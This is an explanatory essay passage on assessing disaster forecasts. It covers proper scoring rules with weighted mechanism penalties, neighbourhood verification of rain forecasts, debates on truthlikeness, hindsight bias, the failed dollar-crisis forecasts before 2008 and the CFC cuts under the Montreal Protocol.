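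| Forecaster | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.83 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.74 | 1.90 | 2.66 | 3.06 |
| Specialist | 0.74 | 4.06 | 6.25 | 7.38 |
| Sceptic | 4.32 | 5.48 | 6.25 | 6.64 |

The specialist and the sceptic tie when the specialist's advantage on the danger equals λ times the sceptic's advantage on the mechanism:

λ = (4.32 − 0.74) / (6.64 − 2.32) ≈ 0.83

The specialist ranks above the sceptic when λ is below 0.83, and the order reverses when λ is higher. The planner beats the sceptic at every weight in the table and the specialist at every weight above zero, so any positive λ in the table puts the planner first. Reporting the weight at which a ranking changes shows readers how much the ranking depends on the choice of weight.

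Changing λ does not give forecasters a reason to misstate their beliefs. The weighted penalty is (1 − λ) times the log score for whether the event happens, plus λ times the log score for the full list of mechanisms. McCutcheon, in *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy*, relies on the fact that any sum of proper scores with non-negative weights is itself proper, which covers every λ from 0 to 1. The same holds for λ above 1, because a forecaster minimises the expected danger and mechanism parts of the penalty separately. When λ is 0, the forecaster has no reason to think about mechanisms.

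Suppose the planner believes that if the water becomes unsafe, there is a 20% chance that an unlisted mechanism will be the cause. Suppose also that the list has only two entries, "listed" and "unlisted". The planner then expects the mechanism part of the score to be 0.72 bits after stating 20%, compared with 1.34 bits after stating 1%. A λ of 0.5 halves both figures, so the planner still does better by stating 20%.

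This works only if the assessor fixes λ in advance and uses the same value whatever happens. Suppose the assessor ignores the mechanism part whenever an unlisted mechanism occurs, on the grounds that nobody could have known, and counts it in full otherwise. The planner would then expect a penalty of 0.26 bits for stating a 20% chance of an unlisted mechanism, and no penalty for stating zero. Forecasters would have a reason to hide their doubts about the list, even though the town needs to hear them.

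The score is proper for any fixed λ, so the choice of λ has to depend on what the score is for. A low λ suits a town deciding whether to store bottled water, because it needs somebody who judges the danger well. If the town wants advice on which equipment to replace, it should use a higher λ. Dunn (2018) similarly says in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* that weights in general should reflect the interests of the person making the forecast or the people scoring it.

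Levinstein connects scores to decisions more directly. He uses a theorem by Mark Schervish to show that, under some natural assumptions, averaging the losses from the many decisions someone might base on a probability produces a proper score. The town could similarly estimate how much it would lose by not preparing at all and by preparing for the wrong mechanism, and choose λ accordingly.

### Why longer lists bring larger penalties

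The size of the mechanism part also depends on how finely the list divides the mechanisms. Suppose a broken pipe had contaminated the water instead. The planner had assigned pipes 0.4 of the danger and the specialist 0.9. If a longer list has separate entries for four kinds of pipe, and each forecaster divides their share equally among them, the planner gives 0.1 to the kind that broke and the specialist gives 0.225.

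| Forecaster | Mechanism part, one entry for pipes (bits) | Mechanism part, four entries for pipes (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Specialist | 0.15 | 2.15 |
| Difference | 1.17 | 1.17 |

Both forecasters' penalties are 2 bits higher on the longer list, although neither has changed their mind. By the conjunction rule, dividing an entry can never lower the penalty. An assessor could therefore make any forecaster score very badly by dividing the list often enough.

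Comparing scores from different lists can therefore rank forecasters in the wrong order. If the planner had used the short list and the specialist the long one, the planner's penalty would have been 1.32 bits and the specialist's 2.15, even though the specialist does better than the planner on each list. A score such as 2.15 bits is little use for judging a forecaster unless it is compared with another forecaster's score on the same list.

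Even then, the difference can legitimately change with the list. If the specialist had known that the town's old iron pipes were the weak ones and had given them a probability of 0.8, the specialist's penalty on the longer list would be only 0.32 bits. The specialist's lead over the planner would grow to 3 bits because the longer list lets the specialist show this knowledge.

When two forecasters have used different lists of mechanisms, the assessor can combine entries on the longer list, adding their probabilities, until it matches the shorter one. This works if each entry on the longer list fits within a single entry on the shorter. Splitting the shorter list's entries would require probabilities that nobody stated. The entry for unlisted mechanisms needs care because it covers less when the list is longer. A forecaster who gives it 0.05 on a list of thirty mechanisms may be more cautious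 than one who gives it 0.2 on a list of three.

### Near misses in rain forecasts

So far, a predicted mechanism has been scored as either right or wrong. If the disaster came from a contaminated delivery of fluoride, someone who expected contaminated chlorine would get no more credit than someone who expected a flood. Weather forecasters face a similar problem when they predict a storm in nearly the right place.

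A forecast marks each cell in a row on a map as wet or dry. It predicts rain only in cell 4, but the rain falls only in the neighboring cell 5. The forecast is wrong about both cells, so its squared errors add up to 2. A forecast of no rain anywhere is wrong only about cell 5, so it gets a better score of 1 despite missing the storm completely. Meteorologists call this the double penalty.

The double penalty matters more as computer models become more detailed, because a model that simulates individual storms can put them in slightly wrong places. In *Scale-Selective Verification of Rainfall Accumulations from High-Resolution Forecasts of Convective Events*, Roberts and Lean tested whether a finer grid alone gives better rain forecasts, and warned that more realistic forecasts are not necessarily more accurate.

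Their method, the fractions skill score, compares neighbourhoods instead of single cells. Roberts (2007) described the approach in a workshop talk as comparing the fraction of wet cells in the forecast with the fraction on radar, over squares of different sizes. With F for the forecast fraction and O for the observed fraction around each cell, the score is

FSS = 1 − Σ(F − O)² / (ΣF² + ΣO²)

A perfect score is 1 and the worst is 0. In the row of cells, a window three cells wide gives these fractions:

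| Cell | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Forecast of rain in cell 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Forecast of no rain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the near miss, the fractions differ only in cells 3 and 6. The sum of the squared differences is 2/9 and the denominator is 6/9, so the score is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. For the forecast of no rain, both values are 3/9 and the score is 0, so the forecaster who predicted the storm now scores higher.

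The near miss also scores 0 with a window of one cell, but it scores 0.8 with a window of five. When one cell in a long row is wet, a forecast that misses it by d cells scores 1 − d/n with a window of n cells, as long as d is no larger than n. Roberts wanted to find the smallest window at which forecasts were accurate enough to use. If a town considers a score of 0.5 good enough, the window has to be at least twice as wide as the miss.

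Ebert, in *A framework for neighbourhood verification of high resolution spatial forecasts*, notes that other neighbourhood methods use different standards for a good forecast. Upscaling, for example, requires only that the forecast's average over a larger area match the observed average. A very wide window has a similar effect in the fractions skill score, because a forecaster then needs to get little more than the amount of rain right. Choosing the window is therefore much like choosing how broadly to describe an event, except that distance on a map provides a common measure of breadth, which descriptions of events lack.

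Mittermaier and Roberts (2011), in *The potential for long-term monitoring of precipitation forecasts against radar data*, report that the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, routinely calculates the score to compare coarse and detailed forecasts fairly.

### What "near" could mean for mechanisms

There is no standard measure of how similar two mechanisms are, so an assessor who wants to reward near misses has to devise one. One option is to count the steps they share. In both the ozone mechanism proposed in 1974 and the one that caused the Antarctic ozone hole, chlorine from CFCs attacks ozone in the same way. The mechanisms differ in how chlorine leaves its reservoir compounds and how ClO turns back into chlorine. A chemist might reasonably consider them closely related.

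Someone deciding where to put instruments would disagree, since the two mechanisms do most of their damage at different heights and in different places. At AIG, the expected defaults and the actual collateral calls both started with trouble in the housing market and involved the same contracts, but the difference between them mattered to a treasurer deciding how much cash to keep.

Scoring forecasts by their numerical error does not always work either. Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, imagines people guessing the number of legs in a house full of able-bodied people, when the right answer is 90. A guess of 94 seems better than a guess of 91, even though it is further from 90, because 91 legs would require somebody with an odd number of them.

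Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, gives an example in which the distance between a forecast and the truth depends on what the forecast is for. A host who needs chairs for fifteen guests would rather have expected fourteen than thirteen. If the host is planning a game in pairs, thirteen is nearer, because thirteen guests, like fifteen, would leave somebody without a partner. The distance between two mechanisms presumably depends on purpose too. As with λ, an assessor needs to know what the forecast is for to choose a sensible distance, and should choose it before the outcome is known.

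### Whether accuracy includes closeness to the truth

Philosophers disagree about whether a measure of accuracy should include closeness to the truth, which they call truthlikeness or verisimilitude. In a standard example, Copernicus thought the Earth's orbit was a circle and Kepler thought it was an ellipse. Strictly, both were wrong, because the Moon and the other planets pull the Earth slightly off its ellipse. If they were equally confident, a score based only on whether each belief is true gives them the same penalty, although Kepler was closer.

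Oddie's *What Accuracy Could Not Be* discusses a reply by the philosopher James Joyce, who raised this example in 1998. Joyce suggested that Kepler would also have believed many more truths, such as that the Earth's distance from the Sun changes with the seasons. Kepler would then rank higher simply by having more true beliefs, so we would not need to measure closeness separately.

Oddie tests this with a small example. Tomorrow's weather will be either hot or cold, and either rainy or dry, and it turns out hot and rainy. One person was certain it would be hot and dry, and another that it would be cold and dry. The first seems clearly closer. But there are fifteen claims about these four possibilities, and each person was wrong about exactly eight of them. The second person was right about some odd claims that the first got wrong, such as that it would be hot if and only if it was rainy.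 Counting true claims therefore does not give the closer forecast a better score.

The obvious remedy is to give more weight to ordinary questions, such as whether it will be hot and whether it will rain. Oddie accepts that this ranks people correctly when they are certain of a single answer, but he objects to using it for people who spread their belief over several answers. He proposes a principle called Proximity: if someone moves all of their belief to whichever of those answers is closest to the truth, their accuracy should not fall. He proves that no proper score can satisfy this principle, given a few other common assumptions about scores.

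The main step of the proof sets the penalty at 1 for being certain of something false and 0 for being certain of something true. Someone who thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true would expect an average penalty of 0.5 for stating 0%, because they would expect to be wrong half the time. Under a proper score, the average penalty for stating 50% can't be higher than that, and Oddie shows that it must be lower. With squared error, for instance, it is 0.25.

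So a person who gives 50% to each of two false answers gets a smaller penalty than someone who gives 100% to one, even if both answers are equally close to the truth. In the weather example, Oddie compares certainty in hot and dry with belief spread equally over all three false answers. If all fifteen claims have equal weight and the penalty is squared error, the certain person's penalty is 0.53 and the undecided person's is only about 0.35, even though the undecided person gave a third of their belief to cold and dry, the answer furthest from the truth.

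Oddie concludes that philosophers still lack an adequate measure of accuracy. Schoenfield thinks Proximity is too strong. Suppose there are three planets. One person is certain there are four, and another divides their belief equally between two and four. Both wrong answers are off by one planet. Proximity does not allow the second person to count as more accurate, but Schoenfield sees no reason why someone who values closeness can't also value spreading belief among the wrong answers.

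She adds a practical reason, which is that someone who may have to bet on a false claim at unknown odds has an expected loss of half the square of their confidence in it. Being certain of one falsehood gives an expected loss of 0.5, while giving 50% to each of two gives 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25. Dunn defends the same position, arguing that the certain person has committed too heavily to one specific mistake.

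Schoenfield replaces Proximity with a weaker requirement. If two people's beliefs are alike except that one puts some probability on an answer closer to the truth and the other puts it on an answer further away, the first person should score better. Suppose Ruth and Tom both give hot and rainy weather 0.4. Ruth gives 0.5 to hot and dry and 0.1 to cold and dry, and Tom does the opposite. If the day is hot and rainy, both get a penalty of 1.32 bits under the ordinary log score. Adding the squared errors for "hot" and "rainy" instead gives a score that is still proper and rewards Ruth for being closer. Her penalty is 0.01 + 0.36 = 0.37, and Tom's is 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61.

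Schoenfield shows that someone whose belief is closer to the truth overall can still score worse under a proper scoring rule if their errors are concentrated in the claims the assessor chose to count. The assessor can avoid this by using the plain difference between the probability and the truth instead of its square, but that score is not proper, because it can reward people for misstating their beliefs. Someone who thinks rain has a 60% chance would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying so and only 0.40 for claiming to be certain of rain.

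Improper scores can also distort the choice of answer. Schoenfield describes somebody whose evidence supports 90% confidence that there are eight planets and 10% confidence that there is one, and rules out every other number. Under an improper score that rewards closeness, this person may expect to do better by moving the 10% from one planet to seven, even though they know there aren't seven. A disaster forecaster could similarly name mechanisms that resemble the most likely one instead of those they think possible.

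Schoenfield and Dunn seem to have the better argument about how to judge forecasts of mechanisms. A safety officer who is certain of one wrong mechanism, even one close to the truth, is likely to guard against only that one, while an officer who spreads their belief across several has reason to guard against several. But Oddie is right that ordinary scores don't automatically reward closeness to the truth. Someone has to decide which claims matter, and that decision affects which forecaster scores better.

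Schoenfield proved her results only for certain kinds of distance. McCutcheon shows that a strictly proper score can reward closeness, in a similar sense, for any finite set of possibilities and any distance between them. His method merges two possibilities at a time, takes the log score on the merged list, and adds up the results, giving more weight to closer pairs.

When the assessor merges hot and rainy with hot and dry, Ruth has given the merged answer 0.9 and Tom 0.5. When the assessor merges hot and rainy with cold and dry, Ruth has given it 0.5 and Tom 0.9, but this pair is further apart and counts for less. If it counts half as much, Ruth's penalty for the two mergers is 0.65 bits and Tom's is 1.08, and their penalties for all the other mergers are equal. The drawback is that somebody who gave the truth no chance still gets an infinite penalty, however close their answer was. McCutcheon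 leaves open whether a score with a maximum penalty could serve the same purpose.

All of these methods require the assessor to fix a distance beforehand, which is a serious difficulty when the mechanism is unlisted. Nobody can say how far a flood is from "something else" before learning what that something is. Mărginean proposes setting the weights only after the truth is known, because nobody can see which answers were close to it until then. This makes the weights easier to choose, but Oddie points out that a score whose weights depend on the truth may no longer be proper. Forecasters who knew that an assessor would judge their closeness later could have a reason to misstate their beliefs, much like those who expected λ to change.

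A partial solution is to group the mechanisms into families and give each family its own "something else" entry. The town's families could be pipes, the treatment works, and floods and other outside causes. The contaminated chemicals would then fall under "treatment works, something else". A forecaster who had assigned 0.3 of the danger to the treatment works would receive a penalty of 1.74 bits for the family, while one who had assigned 0.05 would receive 4.32 bits, regardless of the details either had given. The assessor can weight the family and the exact mechanism separately, and the score stays proper as long as those weights are fixed in advance.

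Someone still has to decide which family an unexpected mechanism belongs to. A delivery of contaminated chemicals could count as a fault at the treatment works, which used them, or as an outside cause, because the supplier made the mistake. The town can reduce disputes by writing a short definition of each family before anyone makes a forecast, and by letting someone who hasn't seen the forecasts decide.

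## Checking for luck, hindsight and false alarms

A forecaster can get a good score through luck, through an assessor's hindsight, or because nobody counted the false alarms. To check for these, an assessor needs to look at the causes of the event, the original wording of the forecast, and the forecaster's other forecasts.

### The dollar crisis that economists expected

In 2004 the United States had a current account deficit of about $660 billion, meaning, roughly, that it spent that much more abroad than it earned there. Foreign central banks, mostly in Asia, covered much of the gap by buying dollar assets, which also kept their own currencies cheap. Economists nicknamed this arrangement Bretton Woods 2, after the post-war system of fixed exchange rates.

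In *Will the Bretton Woods 2 Regime Unravel Soon?*, Roubini and Setser (2005) argued that America's need to borrow was growing faster than the central banks' willingness to lend. They saw a meaningful risk that the arrangement would break down before the end of 2006. If it did, they expected the dollar to fall sharply, long-term interest rates to jump, and shares and houses to lose value. They also expected a severe slowdown in America that would spread to the rest of the world.

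Krugman (2007), in *Will there be a dollar crisis?*, also expected the dollar to fall suddenly. He calculated that even a gradual decline, if fast enough to keep America's foreign debt at a plausible level, would cost investors far more than they expected. At some point they would realise this and the dollar would drop. He called this a "Wile E. Coyote moment", after the cartoon character who runs off a cliff and falls only when he looks down.

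The dollar did weaken before the crisis. *Dollar Crisis* (Elwell, 2008) put the decline since early 2002 at about 25% after inflation, including about 9% in 2007. But in the autumn of 2008, when the banking crisis was at its worst, the dollar rose because frightened investors around the world wanted dollars and US government debt. House prices, share prices and the world economy all fell, as Roubini and Setser had predicted, but the flight from the dollar that they expected to cause this did not happen.

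One reply is that the deficits still helped to cause the crisis by feeding the credit boom. Roubini and Setser had written that central banks' purchases kept American interest rates low, which raised house prices and encouraged people to borrow against their homes. This reply is stronger the more the purchases lowered rates. Roubini and Setser collected estimates ranging from 0.4 percentage points (Goldman Sachs) to between 1 and 1.5 (Stephen Roach of Morgan Stanley). The foreign lending looks like an important cause if the effect was 1.5 points, but the boom would probably have happened anyway if it was only 0.4.

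Even the highest estimate supports a different mechanism from the one in the forecast. Roubini and Setser expected damage when central banks stopped lending, but on this account the damage came from their continued lending. An investor who had prepared for the predicted crisis by selling dollars would have lost money in the autumn of 2008.

Setser later conceded most of this. In *The (almost) dollar crisis of 2007*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, he wrote that the financial system could no longer channel credit to American households, while foreigners had remained willing to accumulate dollars. He and Roubini had underestimated how many dollars emerging economies would buy.

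But he also argued that a dollar crisis had nearly happened. Around the end of 2006, private investors went from buying a net $200 billion or so of long-term American assets a year to withdrawing about $350 billion. The dollar weakened against the euro, and only record purchases by emerging economies' central banks filled the gap. This is decent evidence that the danger was real, but not that it helped cause the banking crisis a year or two later.

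### Whether the stated cause did the damage

The ozone forecasters do much better on this test, because chlorine from CFCs did cause the Antarctic hole. The ozone loss they had predicted near 40 km also occurred, so their claim that CFCs would thin the ozone layer would have been true even if the hole had never opened. Roubini and Setser, by contrast, would have had no slump to point to in 2008 without the collapse in mortgage lending.

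The philosopher Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a well-supported belief can be true by accident. In one of his examples, Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins too. His conclusion is true because of facts about himself, although his evidence was about Jones.

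Somebody who expects the dollar to collapse and concludes that a financial crisis is coming makes the same kind of inference. The general claim follows from the specific one but can also come true in another way. Gettier argued that Smith does not know his conclusion. An assessor has the more practical concern of whether the same reasoning would work again. An official who watched only the current account in 2007 would have learned little about which banks were about to fail.

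The assessor should ask whether the stated cause contributed to the disaster. Asking whether the disaster would have happened without that cause is too strict a test. Removing the swaps might not have saved AIG from its losses on securities lending, for example, but the swaps plainly contributed to its near-collapse. The assessor should also use the forecaster's own description of the cause, because almost any pessimist of 2005 would pass if "a flight from the dollar" were changed to "too much debt".

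### How knowing the outcome changes a judgement

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how far knowing an outcome distorts people's view of the past. He gave students in Israel a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them to estimate the probabilities of four possible outcomes. One group received only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred. The sentence named a different outcome for each group, so it was false for three of them.

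| Outcome of the war | Average estimate without an outcome | Average estimate after reading that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four different events. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher average probability if they had read that it occurred, with an average increase of 10.8 percentage points. Reading about an outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won gave more weight to the statement that British officers had learned caution after sharp defeats.

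Some of this could be reasonable, because an outcome is evidence about what was likely. In Fischhoff and Beyth's example, someone draws four balls from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue, putting each one back, and gets two of each color. If the fifth ball is blue, blue balls are probably more common than they seemed. If every mix was equally likely at the start, the chance of drawing blue rises from 50% to 57%.

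That defence does not cover Fischhoff's second experiment, in which 80 students read an outcome but had to answer as they would have without it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had not known the outcome. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not. An assessor has a similar task, judging what a chemist in 1984 or an insurer in 2006 could have expected.

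People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the visits, the students tried to recall their answers. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events they believed had not.

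The size of hindsight bias is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of attempts to repeat the 1975 study, lists one success and two failures. The success, a 2021 study with 890 participants, found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found an effect of only 0.12 across all comparisons combined. Christensen-Szalanski (1991) combined the results of earlier studies and also found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. The bias could still matter in a close case, but an assessor cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount, such as ten points.

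Documents written before the event are safer to work from. An assessor can also use Fischhoff's design by giving a warning to several readers who don't know what followed, each with a different hypothetical ending. If readers told to imagine a dollar collapse and readers told to imagine a banking panic both find the warning remarkably accurate, it seems prescient only because of the ending they were given.

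### "Almost right" and "right but early"

Experts often defend a forecast after it fails. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political experts' predictions over many years. In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, he studied how experts reacted when events appeared to confirm or contradict their predictions. Some argued they had almost been right. For example, experts who had thought the Soviet Communist Party would keep power were especially likely to say that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had nearly succeeded. Others said their prediction was right but early.

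In Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that American liberals in the 1980s feared Ronald Reagan was driving the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the country could be contained but would not change. Neither group expected Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Afterwards, nearly everyone felt they had been right in some way. Conservatives, for instance, said American pressure had forced the Soviets to change.

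Tetlock found that foxes, his name for experts who drew on many ideas, changed their minds more after a surprise than hedgehogs, who relied on one big idea. In *Expert Political judgment*, his notes on Tetlock's 2005 book, Collins reports that foxes made about 59% of the change in confidence that probability theory required, and hedgehogs 19%. At those rates, if the evidence called for cutting confidence in a theory from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would have gone down to about 62% and a typical hedgehog only to about 74%.

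"I was right except for the mechanism" is a fair defence when the stated source contributed to the harm and the original argument did not depend on the mechanism that turned out to be wrong. Molina and Rowland can use it, because they worried about CFCs on the grounds that chlorine destroys ozone, and it did. An economist who expected a slump only because of a flight from the dollar cannot use it. The assessor can also ask whether the forecaster would have claimed success if the dollar had collapsed. A forecaster who would have done so, and who also claims success now that the dollar has risen, was not really forecasting anything about the dollar.

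A forecaster who changes the predicted mechanism before the event has made a new forecast. Setser says Roubini's main concerns moved to housing and the financial sector after 2005. Roubini deserves credit for that later warning from the date he made it, but it does not make his 2005 paper a success.

A forecaster can fairly claim to have been "right but early" if they gave later dates in advance. In *The end of Bretton Woods 2?*, Setser recalls saying in 2005 that a collapse was possible in 2006, likely before 2008 and almost certain before 2010. By 2006 he was passing on a friendly commentator's suggestion that the forces he and Roubini had described might have "a longer fuse" than they had thought. This was a fair reply because the later dates were already on record. It no longer was by 2010, when the last of those dates had arrived and central banks were still accumulating dollars.

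If a forecast has no final date, the same defence can hardly fail. Suppose the chance of a financial crisis is 10% each year, independently of other years. The chance of at least one within ten years is then 65%. Somebody who predicts a crisis every January will probably be right within that time, and can then say that the previous forecasts were only early.

### Ten warnings and one disaster

A general who predicts victory and then loses may have judged badly or been unlucky. Friedman (2025) points out in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* that the usual solution is to assess many judgements together. If generals give a 70% chance of victory before each of a hundred battles, they should win about seventy.

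The warnings about CFCs and derivatives are well known because harm followed, so they cannot show how often similar warnings come to nothing. Suppose that two advisers assess the same ten dangers, and one danger turns into a disaster. The worrier gives each a probability of 0.6 and the sceptic gives each 0.05. Under the log score, where lower is better, their penalties in bits are:

| Adviser | For the disaster | For each of the nine others | Average over ten |
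|---|---|---|---|
| Worrier | 0.74 | 1.32 | 1.26 |
| Sceptic | 4.32 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

Over all ten dangers, the sceptic did much better than the worrier, who would have come out ahead only if at least three had turned into disasters. A journalist who wrote only about the one disaster would still credit the worrier with foreseeing it. Neither the sceptic nor the worrier could tell the dangers apart. An adviser who gave a probability of 0.6 to the real danger and 0.05 to each of the others would have averaged 0.14 bits per danger.

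If people acted on a warning and nothing happened, it may not have been a false alarm, because their precautions may have prevented the catastrophe. Several warnings about the same housing boom are not separate trials, because one crash could confirm them all.

### When the adviser with the worse score gives better advice

A lower average penalty is not enough to decide whose advice to follow. Suppose each disaster would cost a town $100 million and a precaution against it always works. The precaution is worth buying if its price is less than $100 million multiplied by the chance of disaster. A $1 million precaution is therefore worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 1%, and an $8 million one if it is above 8%.

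A third adviser dismisses every danger, giving each a probability of 0.001. This adviser averages 1.00 bits, still better than the worrier's 1.26. The table shows the town's total cost across all ten dangers, in millions of dollars, if it follows each adviser's probabilities.

| Price of each precaution | Following the worrier | Following the sceptic | Following the dismissive adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
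| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 8 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 150 | 100 | 100 |

When precautions cost $1 million, the town loses ten times as much by following the dismissive adviser as by following the worrier, even though the worrier has the worse score. The sceptic's estimate of 5% also justifies those precautions, though an official might hear "5%" and do nothing. At $8 million the worrier's advice is better than the sceptic's, but at $15 million it is the most expensive to follow.

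The log score does not account for these prices. It penalises the worrier heavily for nine false alarms, which cost the town very little when precautions are cheap and a disaster is ruinous. But the worrier's good advice at $8 million was partly luck. An adviser who gave each danger its actual frequency, 10%, would have led the town to the cheapest choice in every row. The table also leaves out the risk that repeated exaggeration will make officials stop listening before the one real disaster.

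### Bezemer's list of people who foresaw the financial crisis

In *No One Saw This Coming* (2009), the economist Dirk Bezemer set four conditions for counting an analyst as having anticipated the crisis of 2008. The analyst had to explain how they reached their conclusion, and had to show how a fall in property prices would lead to a recession, not just predict the fall. They had to have made the prediction publicly themselves, rather than having it attributed to them later by others. The prediction also had to give some indication of timing.

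Twelve people passed: Dean Baker, Wynne Godley, Fred Harrison, Michael Hudson, Eric Janszen, Steve Keen, Jakob Brøchner Madsen, Jens Kjær Sørensen, Kurt Richebächer, Nouriel Roubini, Peter Schiff and Robert Shiller. Harrison, for instance, wrote in 2005 that the property market would reach its tipping point at the end of 2007 or in early 2008.

Bezemer argued that these forecasters tended to reason from accounts that must balance across the whole economy, since one person's spending is another's income and every debt is somebody else's asset. Such accounts can show that growth depends on households borrowing more each year, which cannot go on indefinitely. These debts played little part in the models that central banks and most academic economists used, and Bezemer said those models did not help anyone anticipate the crisis.

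The conditions deal fairly well with luck and hindsight. Forecasters must have given an explanation, so their reasons can be checked, and the forecast must be on public record, so nobody can rely on memory to claim one. The timing condition limits how far forecasters can excuse a miss by saying they were early. But none of the conditions requires a count of false alarms. Roubini is on the list for his warnings about housing, and his earlier forecast of a dollar crisis by the end of 2006 does not count against him.

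Naked Capitalism's *Anticipating Financial Instability* (2009), which is sympathetic to Bezemer, raises a related objection. Markets always contain "permabears" who predict doom whatever the evidence, so it is no surprise that a few were right. The article replies that Bezemer's forecasters shared a method, which random pessimists presumably would not. That is reasonable, but the shared method might also reflect who Bezemer knew to look for. If 240 analysts each had a 5% chance of publishing a qualifying forecast for those years regardless of the evidence, about twelve would be expected to do so.

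Robin Harding of the *Financial Times* wrote that plenty of economists had talked about global imbalances or excessive credit, but few had traced these to the immediate dangers in the financial system and pressed for action. Bezemer counted only forecasters who had linked property to recession, so they had said more than that credit was excessive. He did not require them to have foreseen a panic among banks or collateral calls at an insurer, so an assessor should check what they wrote before concluding that they foresaw either.

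The Levy Economics Institute's *Why some economists could see the crisis coming* treats the list as evidence that economists can identify bubbles in time. The institute, where Godley worked, had predicted in April 2007 that growth in output would slow "almost to zero sometime between now and 2008". The forecast was good, since an American recession began in December 2007, but it supports the method only if the institute's other forecasts were also good and economists who used the same accounts did not often predict slumps that never came.

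To find out, an assessor would choose a group of economists by the methods in their work published by, say, 2000, and score every dated forecast each of them made over the following decade. The group would have to include people who used balance-sheet accounts and still missed the crisis. The assessor could use Bezemer's conditions to decide which forecasts to count, but would have to apply them to the failures as well.

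## Judging whether the missed mechanism mattered for prevention

An error about the mechanism sometimes makes no difference to prevention. To find out, the assessor identifies the precaution that the general forecast called for and asks whether it would have worked against the mechanism that occurred. In the furniture factory, clearing away the dust to protect the heaters would have worked, but replacing the wiring would not have.

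Clearing away the dust is a remedy at the source, so it works against every mechanism that starts with dust. A guard that keeps dust off the heaters is a barrier, because it blocks one mechanism but not the others. Barriers are often easier to put in place. The owner could fit guards in an afternoon, but would have to give up sanding to get rid of all the dust. Sprinklers and fire exits limit the damage from a fire, whatever started it.

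The forecast also has to give people enough reason to take the precaution. If a forecaster names the right source of danger but predicts a trivial loss, nobody will spend much on removing the source.

### Cutting CFCs before anyone had settled the cause

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while scientists were still arguing over whether chlorine, air currents or solar activity had opened the ozone hole. The treaty required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. Because it cut CFCs at the source, it protected the ozone both near 40 km and over Antarctica. If air currents had caused the hole, the treaty would not have closed it, but would still have reduced the loss near 40 km.

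The hole's role in bringing about the treaty is less clear. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and governments had signed a general convention on protecting the ozone layer in Vienna in March 1985, two months before the British results appeared. Douglass and colleagues describe the Antarctic losses as a vivid backdrop to the negotiations. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates worked from the global forecasts and did not discuss the unexplained hole. Both accounts may be right, since the delegates could have worried about the hole without discussing it.

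Missing the mechanism may have delayed government action somewhat. In 1984 the National Academy of Sciences had lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss to 2–4%, which gave governments little reason to hurry. A chemist who understood by then how polar clouds contribute to ozone loss could have given them a much stronger reason.

### How deep the cuts had to be

The mechanism made more difference to the size of the cuts. CFCs stay in the air so long that the amount there can keep growing after emissions fall:

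Yearly change in stock = emissions − stock / lifetime

CFC-12, one of the two most abundant CFCs, has an atmospheric lifetime of 102 years, so about 1% of the CFC-12 in the air breaks down each year. Suppose the air already holds as much CFC-12 as the world emits in 15 years. Natural processes then remove about 15% of a year's emissions annually (15/102), so the stock stops growing only if emissions fall by about 85%. If emissions fall by half and stay there, the stock keeps growing towards 51 years' worth of the original emissions, more than three times the starting amount.

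Someone who believed the forecasts of the early 1980s might have accepted the growth in chlorine, because it implied losing a few per cent of ozone over a century. The hole made that growth much harder to accept, because ozone over Antarctica was already collapsing at mid-1980s chlorine levels, and the cycle that did most of the damage speeds up with the square of the ClO concentration. To close the hole, governments had to bring chlorine back to roughly its 1980 level, which halving emissions could not do.

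Governments tightened the treaty quickly. In London in 1990 they agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 industrial countries brought the date forward to 1996. The Copenhagen agreement also added methyl bromide to the treaty. Douglass and colleagues count each bromine atom as 60 chlorine atoms when they add up the chlorine and bromine that threaten polar ozone. They write that the amendments followed detailed discoveries about how the hole forms. Industry's progress in finding substitutes must have helped too, because it made the deeper cuts cheaper.

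To estimate what the treaty prevented, researchers have simulated a "world avoided" in which emissions of CFCs and halons (the bromine compounds in fire extinguishers) grow by 3% a year, a modest rate compared with the 9% of the early 1970s.

| | With the treaty | World avoided |
|---|---|---|
| October ozone over Antarctica, 2014 | About 150 Dobson units | Below 100 |
| October ozone over Antarctica, 2060 | Above 300 | Below 50 |
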